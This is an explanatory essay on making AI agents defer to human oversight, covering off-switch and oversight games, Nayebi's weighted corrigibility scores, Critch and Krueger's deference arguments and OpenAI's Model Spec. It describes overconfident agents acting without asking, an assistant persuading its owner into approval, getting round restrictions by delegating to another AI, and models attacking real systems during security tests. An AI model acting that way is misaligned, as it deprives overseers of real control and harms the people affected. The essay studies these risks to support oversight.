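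With these numbers, very little checking would prevent this. The AI does better by asking as long as she checks more than 0.2% of the time, because 0.002 × 50 = 0.1. The large penalty also limits the effect of overconfidence. If she always checks, the AI will skip asking only if it is more than 99.8% sure that the action is safe.

A large penalty works in the table above because a human check never makes a safe action unsafe. It doesn't work in the pricing example because the engineer sometimes fails at tasks that the agent would have completed, so a higher penalty also counts against involving her. A developer who relies on penalties therefore needs people whose interventions rarely cause new accidents, even if they fail to prevent some of the AI's.

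### What the agents learned

In the first experiment, the original AI had learned an efficient route to a goal in a simulated grid, but the researchers then placed lava across the route in three places. When the AI asked and the simulated person checked, the program took a random step that avoided the lava. Unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero during training, while the AI still reached the goal. Both sides ended up intervening at about 28% of steps.

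The simulated person in this experiment could recognise danger but did not know where the goal was. This is encouraging for the oversight of AIs more capable than people, because a person may be able to veto a dangerous step without knowing a better plan.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant with software tools receives an incomplete instruction. For example, a user asks it to give guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say for how long. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned the roles of the AI and the person. On scenarios they hadn't trained on, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. In the worst of ten training runs, it asked at 19.3% of safe steps.

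Asking so few needless questions would be a good result for a real assistant. But a language model played the person, and the researchers had marked the risky steps in advance and attached penalties to them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the AI would ask before a step whose risk nobody had foreseen, and those are the steps where an overconfident AI does the most harm.

The person in the game also can't stop an action that the AI doesn't ask about. *The Oversight Game* defends this as a way to isolate the AI's own reasons for deferring when forced intervention is impractical or impossible. Where intervention is possible, a developer could add a hard-coded override like Carey's.

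Corrections can also interfere with the task. If each correction loses at most ε compared with following the original AI, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100 times ε when γ is 0.99. Shutting the AI down may lose far more than ε, in which case this limit doesn't apply.

### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, removes the AI's confidence from the decision altogether. Its AI maximises a weighted sum of five scores. In order of weight, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task well. The deference score is +1 if the AI waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. One of the conditions on the weights α is

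$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$$

where B is the most that the task can gain or lose. By acting alone, the AI would lose 2α₁ on deference. It could gain at most 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on avoiding irreversible effects and 2Bα₅ on the task, which together come to less than 2α₁. An assistant that was certain the oranges would earn $1,000, and equally certain that the owner would refuse them, would therefore still wait for her answer.

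This prevents the AI from keeping a decision, and the second score gives it a reason not to remove the veto. Persuasion is harder to prevent. The AI loses points for false statements, but when it speaks, it has only its own beliefs to judge what is false. An overconfident assistant that sincerely expects the oranges to sell may tell the owner they will and win her approval.

The AI waits for human approval whenever it can, even when the question isn't worth the person's time. The pricing example gives an idea of how serious this drawback is.

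| How the agent decides | Overconfident agent (states 99%, succeeds 22%) | Calibrated agent (states 97%, succeeds 97%) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the pricing rule to its stated confidence | −2.9 | 0.85 |
| Applies the pricing rule to its past success rate | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Always asks | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Always asking loses 0.2 per task with the calibrated agent and saves 3.55 with the overconfident one. A developer without a record to tell her which agent she had should make it always ask if she saw more than about a 5% chance that it was the overconfident one. With a reliable record, she could avoid the loss in both cases. "The Off-Switch Game" considers a different way to make an AI safer, which is to make it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. An AI that must always ask can keep accurate beliefs, because they no longer determine whether it asks.

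### The people behind the veto

Making deference an AI's top priority doesn't ensure that people benefit. Nayebi proves that an AI can meet the main criteria for corrigibility and still leave people worse off on average. Nayebi's proof that people do benefit relies on the conditions that Carey and Everitt set out, including a "vigilant" overseer, who refuses every action that her information suggests is worse than shutdown.

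Evidence on automation bias suggests that people are unlikely to stay perfectly vigilant, and an AI that asks them about everything may make this harder. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that uncertainty displays and extra steps in an interface can change how much people rely on an AI. But the experiments with warnings about overconfidence showed that making people more sceptical can also make them reject good advice. An AI that asked only about risky actions would take up less of people's attention, but this would again rely on the AI's judgment of what is risky.

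A real AI would also have to learn the five scores from data, and might learn them slightly wrong. Nayebi proves that the chance of it acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible is then at most proportional to the largest error in any situation. This is reassuring if the errors are small everywhere, but ordinary testing may not find the largest one, and a reversed sign like the one in Carey's example would be a large error.

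Nayebi doesn't present the design as a finished solution for current language models. If someone tampers with an AI built this way, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever stop being corrigible, but checking over a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Deferring even when sure

An AI that defers to humans may be overruled when it is right, so designers need a reason to require deference. Critch and Krueger offer an analogy with medicine. Dr. Betty is confident that her patient Allan should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep, but the law requires his consent, and she expects him to refuse. Even if she knows more about anaesthetics than he does, she must still ask and accept his answer, and may not slip the drug in with his other medicines.

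In the off-switch game, an AI defers only because the person's answer is informative. Dr. Betty, by contrast, must respect Allan's refusal even if she learns nothing from it about what is good for him. An AI that follows the same norm still has a duty to ask, however overconfident it is.

The analogy supports deference on decisions about a person's own life better than deference on everything. Critch and Krueger warn that too much deference could be catastrophic. For example, if an AI that ran a city's electrical grid let a single person shut it down, many people might suffer or die. Stopping is not always safe either, as when a car is moving, so they argue that an AI often needs to hand over control in a way that lets someone else continue.

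An AI can defer to people without deferring to any one person. Suppose the grid shuts down only if two operators agree, and each independently gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. They would shut it down by mistake only 0.25% of the time, compared with 5% for one operator, but they would fail to order a necessary shutdown almost 10% of the time.

Designers can also have an AI defer to humans mainly where mistakes are hardest to undo. Critch and Krueger suggest that AI systems should actively seek correction, particularly on decisions that could make them harder to correct later. An AI shop assistant might then order oranges on its own but always ask before changing its spending limit. If it were overconfident, it could still waste money on fruit, but it couldn't use a bad decision to gain authority over later ones.

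### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also publish guidelines on how their models should defer to humans. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version meant to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. These aims can conflict when a model is confident that its overseers are wrong.

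The new Spec mostly resolves the conflict in favour of the people. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model may point out information and consequences a user has overlooked, such as the chance that he will regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI.

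A new section of the Spec asks models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report their disagreements with people's decisions. This gives a confident model a way to object without taking control. The Spec also forbids models from getting around a restriction indirectly or by delegating the work, which would cover an assistant that had another AI place the order.

Another rule requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. This addresses the kind of mistake Anthropic's models made when they attacked real systems during security tests. The rule is less vulnerable to a convenient but mistaken belief because it doesn't depend on the model correctly judging whether its surroundings are real.

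Earlier in 2026, OpenAI explained in *our approach to the model spec* why it limits models' independence. The company treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and does not want models to pursue it autonomously. If models chose which instructions to follow based on what was good for society, OpenAI would have to settle moral questions on a very broad scale. The company accepts that following the chain of command will sometimes lead to results people disagree with.

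Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference. A rule against overriding people applies whether or not a model thinks it knows better. Good character could give the same protection if it includes a commitment to deference. Care for people would not be enough alone, because an overconfident model might believe that overriding them was the caring thing to do. Character may work better than rules in situations that no rule covers.

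Both documents describe what a company wants, which training may not fully achieve. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers and so not teaching a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. Persuasion seems likely to produce hard cases, because the Spec lets a model raise consequences that a user has overlooked, but the model has to judge which ones matter. An overconfident shop assistant could leave the decision with the owner, as the Spec requires, and still mention only the risks of ordering too few oranges.
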